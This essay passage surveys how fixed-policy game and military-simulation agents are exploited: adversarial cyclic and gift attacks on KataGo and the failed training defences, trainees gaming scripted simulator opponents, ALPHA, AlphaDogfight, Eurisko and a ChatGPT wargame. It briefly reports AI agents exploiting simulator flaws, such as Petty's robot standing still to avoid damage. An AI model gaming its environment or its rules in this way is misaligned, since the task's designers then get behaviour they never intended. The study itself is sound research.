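More search helps KataGo, but only partly. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had learned to counter deeper search. In its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture, compared with about six in games with less search. This resembles the horizon effect in chess. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with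 a billion visits.

### A person learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the cyclic attack by studying records of the adversary's games, and then used it without help from a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by people outside the team, which was then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. Pelrine also won when the program started with three, five and nine extra stones. With nine extra stones, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

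Pelrine beat KataGo and another learned program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other people have since used the attack successfully against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt. The computer adversary was less successful against programs it had not trained against, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It kept predicting KataGo's replies even when playing a different program. A person who understands the aim of the attack can adjust when the opponent replies differently.

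Finding the attack was much harder than using it. KataGo's code and networks were public, and many amateurs and professionals had practised with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. They list rings among the known difficulties of Go programs, but nobody knew that an opponent could produce them consistently. The adversary took about a million games to learn the attack, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 270 years.

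A person might still have found the attack. Most KataGo users wanted to improve their own play or analyse games, so few may have looked for ways to beat it with bad moves. In chess, Nakamura and other masters used trial and error to find a repeatable way to beat Rybka. The Go case shows that a serious weakness can go unnoticed for years even when a program's design is public, and that unlimited practice against a copy can reveal it.

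Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo had learned by self-play in much the same way as KataGo, so once the attack on KataGo existed, an opponent who knew this had good reason to try it on them too. FineArt's developers have not published its code, but Tseng and colleagues think it probably uses the same principles. An attacker can therefore practise on a public program and then use the result against a private one.

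### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, Wu began adding positions from the cyclic attack to KataGo's training, at first as the starting point for only 0.08 per cent of its practice games. By May 2023, the original adversary had won none of 400 games against an updated KataGo that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same version at 4,096 visits. The extra training lowered its win rate against the 2022 version from 97 to 56 per cent.

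Tseng and colleagues tested this defence again after more training, along with two defences of their own. The table shows some of their results and the original attack. The last column compares the total computing used to train the attacker with the total for the program it attacked.

| Program attacked | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
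| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on attack positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on attack positions | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo May 2024, trained on more attack positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Final cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
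| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo makes this mistake although it trained under the rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the new cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack had stopped working, and the cyclic attack won only 3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built larger rings and beat the updated program.

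For their second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every adversary it had trained against, but a new one won 42 per cent of games even at 65,536 visits. Two fresh adversaries, which had not taken part in the earlier rounds, won 81 and 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but only about 5 per cent at 4,096, so the defence made the program harder to attack. It also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the undefended 2022 version won 66 per cent of games against the defended one.

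The vision transformer was the third defence. Its row in the table overstates the compute needed for the attack because it includes the original adversary's training. Adapting that adversary took about 409 GPU-days, less than the 563 used for the transformer itself. Tseng and colleagues also mention a 2024 program that combined convolutional and transformer layers. It handled ring positions better than a similar convolutional program but still misjudged some of them.

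An amateur can avoid almost all of these traps, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. The variants look much alike to a person, so someone who knows how to stop one can probably stop the others. KataGo learned to handle the examples it had trained on, but it didn't reliably handle rings of a different size or with a different group inside. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could also carry out several of the attacks against the defended programs.

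Defending against a known attack took much less computation than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, while training the defender took 282. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might eventually become safe if developers could produce many varied attacks with less computation. They also suggest updating a program while opponents are still learning to exploit it, so that they are no longer practising against a frozen policy.

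### What carries over to rule-based agents

People wrote KataGo's search procedure and some of its inputs, but its judgment of positions is learned, so it is not a rule-based agent. These win rates are therefore not estimates of how often a scripted opponent would lose.

The training method does apply to scripts, because it needs only an opponent with a fixed policy that can be run repeatedly. The drone described earlier, which learned to stay in the blind spot behind a scripted pursuer, found its tactic in much the same way. As in poker, a strong record can also hide a weakness that opponents can exploit repeatedly.

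The passing rule is the most direct evidence about rules because people wrote it by hand. It stopped one trick but made another possible. A designer who adds a rule to a scripted agent takes the same kind of risk, although one example isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

Weaknesses in rule-based agents are probably easier to find than the cyclic attack was. Someone with a script's code can read it to look for missing cases, and players of Full Spectrum Command soon learned the enemy's script just by playing. A rule-based Go program can also avoid the mistake about rings, because a programmer can write a short routine that counts each liberty once, whether the stones form a ring or a line.

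Explicit rules also make known faults easier to correct. Go programs often misjudge ladders, sequences in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. Wu solved this in KataGo with a hand-written routine that calculates whether the group can escape and passes the answer to the network. Training on examples of rings did not correct that fault as completely. But a programmer can write such a routine only after someone has discovered the fault, and only if the correct answer is simple enough to calculate. Calculating it is easier for a ladder than for an ambush in a military simulation.

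## Scripted opponents in military training simulators

An opponent in a military training simulator can lose every fight and still be useful if the trainees learn something, whereas any reliable way of beating KataGo was a fault because its developers wanted it to win. Trainees who beat a predictable opponent by exploiting a quirk of the software may learn nothing that would work against a real enemy. But instructors need to be able to predict the opponent themselves, because they plan exercises around what it will do.

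### How developers build simulated forces

ModSAF was a widely used US system that newer ones were replacing by 2003. *Benefits and Consequences of Automated Learning in Computer Generated Forces Systems* (Petty, 2003) explains how it worked. One personal computer or workstation could control a roughly battalion-sized force of vehicles such as tanks and helicopters. ModSAF had a library of tactical behaviours based on doctrine, the official guidance on how a force fights. An operator assigned one of these behaviours to a vehicle, platoon or company, and the software carried it out.

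ModSAF therefore acted as a rule-based agent only between the operator's orders. If a trainee had learned where a platoon would go next, the operator could send it somewhere else. Petty points out that operators improve with experience, so a system that includes its operator can learn even if its software can't.

Forces that follow doctrine should be somewhat predictable. Officers study an enemy's doctrine partly to anticipate its moves, so a trainee who uses it to predict a flanking attack has learned something useful. But if the simulated tanks also happen to pause at every treeline, the trainee may learn to wait for the pause, which only works in the simulator.

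The Dutch air force uses the state-machine software Smart Bandits to control opponents in simulated combat beyond visual range, where pilots fight with radar and long-range missiles. According to Gerretsen and colleagues, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) developed it so that instructors and simulator operators, not only programmers, could write behaviour. Users draw a state machine as boxes and arrows. *Rapid Adaptation of Air Combat Behaviour* (Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two states. In the Patrol state, an aircraft flies back and forth between two points. When it detects a hostile aircraft, it changes to the Approach state and flies towards it. A trainee who knew this could appear briefly at the edge of the aircraft's radar range and draw it away from the area it was patrolling.

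The models that pilots train against are larger. For example, one tactic for a pair of fighters has ten states. In it, the pair detects its opponents, chooses a formation and divides up the targets. Each fighter then attacks, reassesses the situation, and either evades incoming missiles or picks a new target.

In *Calculated Moves*, a doctoral thesis on air-combat opponents, Toubman (2020) explains that developers often discover only in a model's final tests that they have specified no reaction to some situations. Writing the models is slow, and Toubman cites an estimate that developers reuse only 10 to 15 per cent of them. Simulators therefore offer few different opponents, and trainees get to know them.

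### The evidence that trainees game the simulator

The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) reviewed how well US military simulations represented people. Its panel concluded that users wanted less predictable forces, "to prevent trainees from gaming the training simulations". The panel based this conclusion on three workshops, formal briefings and informal conversations with defence officials and contractors. It did not observe trainees or count how often they gamed the simulations.

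*Representing Human Behavior in Military Simulations* (1997), the National Research Council panel's interim report, explains that when the rules are fixed, a trainee can easily learn which sequence of actions works in a given type of situation. This matters because the lesson may depend on details of that simulation and not on any general principle. The great majority of the models in use, including one based on Soar, had fixed, predictable rules. The panel acknowledged that such rules are easier to understand, debug and change.

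Researchers have since made similar statements without measuring the effects they describe. In 2016 Toubman and colleagues wrote that trainees can learn to exploit badly written opponents on purpose, and that this is usually counterproductive. Toubman repeated the point in his thesis and added that predictable opponents may bore trainees. Both works cite the same 2011 survey of adaptive games and simulations, so they are not independent evidence. Gorton and colleagues in Norway made a similar remark in 2024 as background to their own survey.

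Aptima's *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot training* makes the same complaint about scripted forces in the United States. It adds that novices sometimes make mistakes so large that the script has no response to them. Aptima had a reason to stress these faults, because it led a project to develop alternatives to scripted forces.

Most of these statements come from people who build or study simulators. The statements span more than 25 years and agree with each other, and van Lent and colleagues made a similar observation about Full Spectrum Command, so trainees probably do game scripted opponents. None of these writers reports how many trainees do this, how many exercises it takes, or whether they later perform worse against people.

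In their 2016 experiments, Toubman and colleagues simulated fights between two pairs of fighters, each pair controlled by a script. When both pairs used the ten-state tactic, one pair won 46 per cent of the fights. Its win rate fell to 13 per cent when the researchers gave its opponents a tactic designed to counter the ten-state one.

This gives only a rough idea of what someone who knows a training script can gain by planning against it. A fight without a hit counted as a loss for the pair under test, so the opponents may not have shot it down in all of the other 87 per cent. The researchers did not test the counter-tactic against other opponents, so it may have been a better tactic in general. Because a script flew the counter-tactic, the result does not show how well a trainee could find one or carry it out.

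### How dynamic scripting varies an opponent

Toubman wanted to produce more varied opponents without losing the readable rules that instructors rely on. He used dynamic scripting, a learning method that Pieter Spronck and colleagues had developed for video games. It tries different combinations of rules, all written by people, and uses the successful ones more often.

Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2014), in *Improving Air-to-Air Combat Behavior Through Transparent Machine Learning*, applied the method to two fighters attacking a third. They first wrote 31 rules for each fighter. One rule told the fighter to fire if it had missiles left and its radar had locked on to an enemy within 80 units. Another told it to turn roughly towards any enemy radar it detected. Every rule started with a weight of 50.

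Before each fight, the program made a script by drawing six rules at random, with higher-weighted rules more likely to be drawn. It added some default rules, such as flying towards the enemy's patrol area when no other rule applied. There are about 736,000 ways to choose six rules from 31, although many of the resulting scripts would behave alike. If two rules applied at the same moment, the fighter followed the one the researchers had given higher priority.

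After the fight, the program scored the result and adjusted the weights of the rules that the fighter had used. The score rewarded winning, finishing quickly and saving missiles. In the 2016 version, the score was simply 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the adjustment was

change in weight = max(−25, 50 × (2 × score − 1))

A win added 50 and a loss subtracted 25. The 2016 version also drew one rule for each state, so every script formed a complete state machine.

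For example, suppose an aircraft has two versions of its Patrol state, a straight line and a triangle, each with a weight of 50. The program is equally likely to choose either. If it chooses the triangle and wins, the triangle's weight rises to 100, and its chance of being chosen in the next fight rises to 100/150, or two-thirds. If the program then loses using the triangle, and the straight line's weight is still 50, the triangle's weight falls to 75 and its chance to 75/125, or 60 per cent.

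The script stays fixed during a fight but can change before the next one. A trainee who has fought it several times may notice which version is becoming more common. A trainee who knew the formula could lose on purpose to a weak manoeuvre so that the program used it more often. With these numbers, the program would have to lose twice to cancel the effect of one such win. Nobody in these studies tested this, and trainees may have little reason to lose deliberately.

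Dynamic scripting helped the pair of fighters recover from the counter-tactic. Toubman and colleagues added eight alternative states to the ten original ones and let the pair learn over 50 fights. Against the counter-tactic, the pair won about half the time for most of the run, compared with 13 per cent for the original script. Its win rate rose to 80 per cent between the 28th and 42nd fights but then fell back, which the researchers attribute to random factors such as whether missiles hit.

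The improvement against the original tactic was smaller, from 46 to about 55 per cent. The researchers report a best result of 80 per cent, but they calculated each figure from only ten runs. A pair with a constant 55 per cent chance of winning each fight would win at least eight out of ten about 10 per cent of the time.

The researchers also changed the opponents' tactic after the pair had spent 50 fights learning to beat a different one. The pair's win rate dropped at once, then recovered to between 40 and 60 per cent, taking about 30 fights to peak. Since 50 fights lasted about three and a half hours, 30 would take roughly two hours. A human team usually flies fewer fights than that in a session. Toubman and colleagues suggest running faster simulations between sessions, but these would need a stand-in that fights like the trainees.

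Success against scripts may also be a poor predictor of success against people. Toubman and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which Teng and colleagues trained a neural network for close-range air combat. After 120 fights, it won 93 per cent of the time against a scripted opponent. It never won more than 40 per cent of the time against trainee pilots, and less than 10 per cent against experienced ones.

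### Toubman's trial with fighter pilots

Toubman then compared generated opponents with handwritten ones in a simulator with four linked cockpits. Professionals had already written four models in Smart Bandits, each controlling a group of four enemy aircraft. Toubman split these models into their states and added variants of some states, such as a left turn in place of a right turn. Dynamic scripting then learned over 40 simulated fights against each of two enemy formations. He kept the version of each state with the highest weight, which gave him four new models. All eight models were fixed state machines that did not adapt to the pilots.

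Sixteen active Dutch F-16 pilots took part, and a former pilot replaced one who had to leave early. They flew in teams of four, without knowing which opponents were handwritten. Three teams fought all eight opponents in random order, and two teams with less time flew nine fights in total. Five weapons instructors then judged recordings from two of the three teams that had fought every opponent, using a questionnaire with nine five-point ratings. The table shows the average for five of these ratings.

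| What the instructors rated | Handwritten | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | Equivalent |
| Opponents tested the pilots' tactical skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | Equivalent |
| Opponents came close enough to matter tactically | 3.18 | 3.92 | Generated higher |
| Opponents reacted to the range of the pilots' weapons | 2.75 | 3.33 | Generated higher |
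| Opponents threatened pilots who were trying to fire | 2.26 | 2.71 | Inconclusive |

Toubman counted two average ratings as equivalent if a test showed that they differed by less than a set margin. An ordinary test looks for evidence that two averages differ, and a small study may find none because it has too little data. Six of the nine ratings passed the equivalence test, including the two in the table. Their margins ranged from 0.59 to 0.94 points on a five-point scale, so averages more than half a point apart could still count as equivalent.

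Toubman interprets the two higher scores as a sign that the generated opponents were more challenging. In an interview with the journalist Nieke Roos, he said the instructors' ratings confirmed that the generated models were at least as good as the handwritten ones. He is more cautious in his thesis, where he calls the generated models valid "to a moderate extent". He had only five assessors, whose ratings agreed moderately, and he had tested the questionnaire only informally.

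The trial did not test whether the generated opponents were harder to exploit. No team fought the same opponent twice, so the pilots could not learn an opponent's habits and use them later. The questionnaire had no question about whether the opponents were predictable. Because the generated models were frozen, a pilot could in principle learn them just as well as the handwritten ones. The advantage of generating models would be having more of them, since the simulator could then go longer without repeating one.

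In a better test, two groups of pilots would repeatedly fight a simulated opponent, one group against a fixed script and the other against a varying script. Both groups would then fight an unfamiliar human opponent. Researchers could measure how quickly the pilots learned to exploit each script and whether what they learned helped them against the human.

### Petty's case against opponents that learn

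Wray, Priest and colleagues (2015) observe in *Requirements for Future SAFs* that most simulated forces are designed to be tactically realistic, meaning they carry out good tactical decisions. But the best tactical decision may not suit the lesson. Petty gives the example of an instructor who wants trainees to practise defending against a hasty attack, one made with little preparation. If the simulated enemy has learned that hasty attacks fail, it will do something else, and the trainees won't get that practice. An opponent that learns too well may also overwhelm and discourage them.

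Petty sorts the possible results of learning into four categories, according to whether the new behaviour fits the force's doctrine and whether a person might plausibly behave that way.

| Category | What the software has learned | Petty's view of the effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Nothing new | No effect |
| Improved | New behaviour within the force's doctrine | Better and more varied opponents, but less control for the instructor |
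| Altered | Some behaviour outside doctrine, all of it plausible for people | More variety, but trainees may practise against the wrong tactics |
| Martian | Some behaviour that no person would plausibly show | More variety, but even less training value |

The Martian category covers software that exploits the simulator as well as software that behaves oddly. In one of Petty's early experiments, a simulated robot that was supposed to explore hostile terrain learned to avoid damage by standing still for as long as the rules allowed. A simulated enemy could similarly learn to use a flaw in the terrain model, and trainees would then have to defend against something that can't happen outside the simulator.

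Petty considers the problem more serious when armed forces use simulations for analysis. If analysts run the same battle with an old missile and then with a new one, and the simulated enemy learns between runs, they can't tell whether the missile or the enemy's new behaviour caused any difference in the results. They also can't repeat the first run to check. Analysts therefore need an opponent that behaves the same way each time.

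Petty quotes a report that some developers of simulated forces chose not to use Soar's ability to learn new rules. Users expected these forces to perform like experts from the start, without a costly training phase. A trainee could therefore face a Soar agent whose rules never changed.

Petty argues from reasoning and a few examples, and he ran no experiment comparing trainees. He accepts that learning can be useful, especially for gathering the knowledge that goes into a model before anyone trains against it. Much of his objection applies only to software that keeps learning between exercises.

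### Replies to Petty

In 2014, Toubman and colleagues described the option of letting the software learn in advance and then freezing it. Developers can stop dynamic scripting at any time, inspect the rules and their weights, and extract a fixed script. The instructor then knows what the opponent will do, and an analyst can use the same opponent in every run. But returning trainees can also learn the opponent's behavior, so freezing the script brings back the predictability that learning was meant to remove.

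Another reply is to limit what the software can learn. In 2016 Toubman and colleagues argued that dynamic scripting helps keep behaviour within doctrine because it never alters the rules. In Petty's terms, experts can try to keep the results in the Improved category by approving each rule. But acceptable rules can still combine badly. In Toubman's early tests, an aircraft that was attacking one enemy while another attacked it seemed to switch back and forth between attack and defence, because small movements by the two enemies kept triggering different rules. Toubman thought this behaviour might work quite well against other software but was too unlike a human pilot's for training.

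He therefore changed the method to produce state machines, in which only one state can be active at a time. Some oddities remained. One instructor said that some of the generated opponents' manoeuvres were interesting for training but unrealistic, because they seemed to offer no direct tactical advantage.

Developers can also randomise an opponent's behaviour without letting the opponent learn. The National Research Council recommended this in its 1997 report, partly because human behaviour varies. If the program records the starting number for its random draws, an analyst can reproduce a fully automated run exactly, while a trainee who doesn't know the number can't predict the draws. But random variation is only useful if all the options are reasonable. In its 1998 report, the Council called for variety from reasoned behaviour as well as from chance.

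The US Air Force Research Laboratory's "Not So Grand Challenge", named for its modest budget, tried to develop opponents that would respond to trainees more intelligently than a script does. Eight companies, led by Aptima, took part, and the laboratory compared seven agents in more than 70 scenarios with different starting positions, weapons and fuel for the aircraft. According to *A testbed for developing & evaluating AI pilots* (Freeman, Watz and Bennett, 2019), the test system gave the agents a description of the enemy formation similar to what a controller in a radar aircraft would give pilots. An agent could also query the system to find out whether it was within range of the enemy's weapons.

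The laboratory scored the agents on 11 measures, including enemy aircraft shot down for each loss, time spent within lethal range and fuel use. According to Aptima, each agent did well in some scenarios and badly in others. The scores measure how well the agents fought, but not how quickly a trainee could learn to exploit them. Aptima's account doesn't explain how each agent made its decisions, so readers can't tell from it whether learned agents did better than scripted ones.

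In a follow-on project, *System to smartly match AI adversaries to pilot trainees*, Aptima planned an automated "librarian" that would use the differences between the agents to choose one suited to each trainee and scenario. The simplest version would follow a rule, such as choosing the agent that most often shot down opponents who turned away when low on fuel. More complex versions would use instructors' predictions or a statistical model of the trainee's progress.

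A library like this could give trainees several opponents to learn, and an instructor could still repeat any of them as long as the agents stay frozen. If the librarian always chooses the same agent for a given scenario, a trainee who repeats the scenario will meet the same opponent and can learn its habits. Choosing at random among several suitable agents would make those habits harder to learn.

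Instructors can also vary an opponent by controlling it manually, as Gorton and colleagues described in 2024. An instructor who notices that a pilot has learned the script can change the opponent's plan at once, and can also make sure the pilot gets the situation the lesson requires. This addresses both the trainee's gaming of the script and Petty's worry about control, but it takes up the instructor's time during every exercise.

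## Contests between people and machines in air-combat simulation and wargames

Trainees can learn to beat many scripted opponents, but some agents built from if-then rules are much harder to beat. The strongest example is ALPHA, a controller for simulated fighter aircraft. In 2016 its developers reported that Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, had lost every time he flew against it.

### ALPHA and Gene Lee

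*Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes ALPHA as an opponent for pilots to train against. Nicholas Ernest's company, Psibernetix, developed ALPHA with the US Air Force Research Laboratory. ALPHA fights beyond visual range, with radar and missiles.

ALPHA consists largely of fuzzy rules, like the jinking rule described earlier. Another rule fires a missile if the launch computer's confidence is moderate and the accuracy of shots in the mission is very high. Such a system needs a rule for every combination of inputs, so the number of rules grows quickly as inputs are added. If each input can be low, medium or high, three inputs need 27 rules, but ALPHA's 150 or so inputs would need 3¹⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10⁷¹.

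Psibernetix therefore divided the problem among many small fuzzy systems and joined them in a tree. Ernest and Cohen acknowledge that this may miss interactions between inputs in different parts of the tree. An opponent might find a combination of conditions that the tree handles badly, even though each small system handles its own part well.

One branch of the tree estimates how threatened each aircraft is. Its first system estimates the effective range from the distance to an enemy and the altitudes of both aircraft. The second combines this range with the enemy's bearing and rate of turn to produce a score between 0 and 100 per cent. If the score exceeds a threshold, ALPHA tries to fire missiles defensively. An opponent who knew the threshold might briefly push the score above it and then turn away, so that ALPHA wasted one of the four missiles each aircraft carries.

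Psibernetix used a learning program called EVE to tune the rules. EVE created a population of ALPHA controllers, tested and scored each in simulated fights, then produced a new population and repeated the process. The score counted kills, misses and losses, and EVE also subtracted points for as long as an aircraft was under threat, which favoured controllers that won without coming close to being hit. The controllers first trained against an older program from the laboratory and later against fixed versions of ALPHA.

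People also added tactics from expert pilots and adjusted ALPHA after testing it against human players. ALPHA is only partly rule-based in the sense used here, because a machine set many of its rules.

In the fights that Ernest and Cohen describe, four ALPHA aircraft faced two blue ones. All six could fly equally well, but the blue pair had longer-range missiles and support from a radar aircraft. ALPHA tried to overcome this disadvantage by attacking from two sides. One of its aircraft fired a missile as a feint, at a distance where the target could escape only by turning away. That turn cut off the target's best escape from a second ALPHA aircraft on the other side, which then fired two missiles. The feint worked because dodging is the sensible response for any opponent. The blue aircraft were apparently flown by software, so these fights do not show how a human pilot would have reacted.

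Lee was a former air battle manager, an officer who directs fighters from the ground or from a radar aircraft. He had also flown in several types of fighter and taught enemy tactics. He easily beat the laboratory's older program, but he failed to score a kill in repeated attempts against the improved version of ALPHA, which shot him down each time after a long fight.

Lee had helped Psibernetix develop ALPHA's tactics, so he knew them unusually well. His defeats are good evidence that knowing how an agent fights may not be enough to beat it. But he was outnumbered two to one, and Psibernetix's interface for human players gave them only "modest, but reasonable" control of the two blue aircraft. The paper does not report how many times he fought. Lee and Ernest were two of its six authors, and they called the results preliminary. A stronger test would have compared Lee with equally skilled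 players who didn't know ALPHA's tactics.

ALPHA's developers wrote that human opponents might try to confuse it with strange, inefficient or even suicidal manoeuvres that its training fights would not have prepared it for. ALPHA can adjust during a mission, for example by changing the range at which it fires if the enemy keeps dodging its missiles. But it adjusts by a rule that an opponent could learn. A pilot who knew the rule might dodge a few distant shots to change when ALPHA fires next.

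ALPHA's operators can use software to translate its rules into formal logic and check whether the rules obey a safety requirement from every possible starting condition. An opponent who obtained a copy could use the same method to look for situations that ALPHA handles badly.

### Falco's five wins over an F-16 pilot

The AlphaDogfight Trials are a better-documented contest, although a learned agent won. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) organised them to test whether software could learn close-range air combat. In the first two events, agents from eight teams fought the Johns Hopkins laboratory's practice opponents, from Zombie and the scripted BUD FSM up to the self-taught AlphaMav0. The teams' agents later fought each other. In the final in August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN by 16 kills to 4, according to DeMay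 and colleagues.

Heron's agent, Falco, then fought an Air Force F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger and won all five fights. Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. Heron had trained Falco for about five weeks, in billions of simulated fights against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, believed this variety made Falco robust against unfamiliar opponents.

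The fights used only guns, in a simplified form. Each aircraft damaged the other by keeping it inside an imaginary cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, rather than by firing bullets. The cone was about 50 feet across at its far end, roughly the length of an F-16, so the format rewarded precise aim. Falco received exact information about the position and movement of both aircraft. Banger had to work out much of this from a virtual-reality display, although the organisers designed it to give him similar information.

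The simulation also left out the training safety rules that forbid passing within 500 feet of another aircraft and shooting from certain head-on angles, and both sides routinely did these things in the trials. Banger said that pilots form habits from following the rules, and that Falco could exploit his reluctance to risk a collision. The machine may therefore have benefited from its human opponent's predictability. But Banger also didn't endure the physical strain of hard turns, which would have made a real fight harder for him.

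Falco won the early fights quickly by turning hard and shooting as the two aircraft met. Banger could probably predict this attack after one or two fights, but Falco's aim was so accurate that he also needed a counter he could carry out precisely enough.

The rules did not allow agents to learn during the events, so Falco's policy was fixed, but Banger could change his tactics between fights. In the fifth, he manoeuvred sharply out of the plane of the fight and took the fight down towards the minimum permitted altitude. He survived the early passes for the first time, but still lost.

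Bell thought Banger was trying to exploit a weakness of Heron's earlier agents. In previous trials, those agents had gone below the minimum altitude in almost half of the situations where they were defending. Heron had spent its preparation for the final trying to fix this, and its new agent, Falco, did not repeat the fault. If Bell was right, Banger understood the old weakness but faced a corrected version. Kasparov had a similar problem in 1997, when Deep Blue differed from the chess programs he knew.

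Five fights are too few to measure how much Banger could have learned. A pilot with a one-in-four chance of winning each fight would lose all five about 24 per cent of the time. The contest took about 10 minutes, so he had little opportunity to try other tactics or study recordings. DeMay and colleagues concluded that the best agents could beat expert pilots, but cautioned that some features of the contest, such as the agents' perfect information, were unrealistic.

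### From simulation to real aircraft

DARPA next put learned agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In September 2023, the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots aboard the X-62A had not needed to take over during the dogfights, but it did not say who won.

The X-62A programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. A pilot who learned an agent's habits on one flight might have faced a different agent on the next. The programme aimed to test whether agents trained by machine learning could fly safely and follow the rules of air-combat training, and the published information is not enough to compare the pilots' tactics with the agents'.

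The US Air Force set up a related project, VENOM, to fit six ordinary F-16s with equipment for testing autonomous software. The first three aircraft arrived at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in April 2024. A pilot stays on board and can start or stop the software. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested Helsing's learned agent Centaur in a Gripen E fighter. Centaur flew the aircraft in simulated combat beyond visual range, once against a real Gripen D.

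No published account of these flights describes pilots who studied a fixed version of an agent at length and then fought it again. Lee came closest in simulation, because he knew ALPHA's tactics and fought it repeatedly, but his matches were informal. A proper test would give pilots a copy of the agent to study for several weeks, as Kramnik had with Deep Fritz, and compare their results before and after.

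### Eurisko and the rules of a fleet-building game

In a wargame, players command opposing sides in an imaginary conflict. The written rules can have gaps too, and in 1981 a computer program called Eurisko found some that human players had missed. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, created Eurisko. It started with rules of thumb written by people and could change them or invent new ones.

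Lenat used Eurisko to prepare for a national tournament of *Trillion Credit Squadron*, a science-fiction game in which players design a fleet within a fixed budget. Eurisko tested designs in thousands of simulated battles, and Lenat reviewed the results and discarded ideas that looked unpromising. Most human players built a conventional mixture of ships. Eurisko won the tournament with a fleet made up mainly of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons.

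The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but Eurisko found another unusual approach. Damaged ships slowed the whole fleet, so its fleet destroyed its own damaged ships to stay mobile. Lenat won again, and the organisers told him they would end the tournament if he entered a third time.

Eurisko's response to the organisers' rule change shows why closing one gap in the rules may not be enough. The attacker that beat KataGo's passing rule also found a new weakness after a correction. Lenat wrote in 1983 that he deserved about 60 per cent of the credit for Eurisko's wins and the program 40 per cent, and that neither could have won alone. Eurisko found fleets that were strong under the rules, and the other players had too little time to prepare a counter, so the wins don't show that it could predict its human opponents.

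### Millennium Challenge 2002

People can also beat a force by knowing what it expects an enemy to do. Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise with about 13,500 participants, combined live forces with computer simulations. People commanded both sides, so the exercise is only an analogy for what might happen to a rule-based AI agent.

The American side, called Blue, was testing new methods that relied on rapid strikes and superior information. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded Red, the force of an imaginary Persian Gulf country. He expected Blue to intercept or disrupt electronic communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier and used light signals to launch aircraft.

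When Blue sent an ultimatum, Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. Red fired many missiles at once and sent in small boats, some loaded with explosives. In the simulation, the attack sank an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships.

The controllers put the ships back into the game because thousands of people and live units were waiting to carry out the rest of the exercise. But they also restricted what Red could do next. Van Riper complained that they ordered him to leave air-defence equipment where Blue could destroy it, and he gave up command of the Red force. The official report by US Joint Forces Command acknowledged that the controllers eventually constrained Red's free play so much that the end state was scripted. Blue's final victory is therefore not evidence that its methods would have worked against Van Riper.

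Joint Forces Command and others who defended the exercise also disputed the meaning of Red's early success. They argued that the fleet was unrealistically close to the shore because it had to avoid real shipping, and that the simulation did not represent the ships' defences properly. If they are right, Red's attack worked partly because of faults in the simulator, and Petty worried that trainees might learn lessons of this kind. The number of ships sunk is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen in a real battle.

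This objection applies less to Van Riper's use of couriers, which exploited Blue's reliance on electronic information and did not depend on where the simulation placed the ships. A rule-based agent that recognised attacks only from radio traffic could have the same weakness. An opponent who knew what information the agent used could exploit it without knowing the agent's exact rules.

### ChatGPT as Russia

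Wargame designers can use a language model as an opponent without writing a response to every situation. Language models are not rule-based agents, because they learn from large amounts of text. The model normally doesn't change during a game, but it can respond to earlier moves if they are included in its prompt. Its output is often partly random, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions.

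*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which George Mason University's National Security Institute used ChatGPT 4.0 to play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. The game began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, under military escort, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Over five turns, the attachés and officers had to agree on a response while ChatGPT chose Russia's actions.

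The designers combined the learned model with hand-written rules. Their prompt gave Russian institutions different weights, with the greatest for Putin's regime, and penalised actions that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home. They also instructed ChatGPT to adjust the weights during play, for example by adding 0.1 to the Defence Ministry's weight if NATO used force and 0.1 to the Foreign Ministry's if diplomatic criticism increased.

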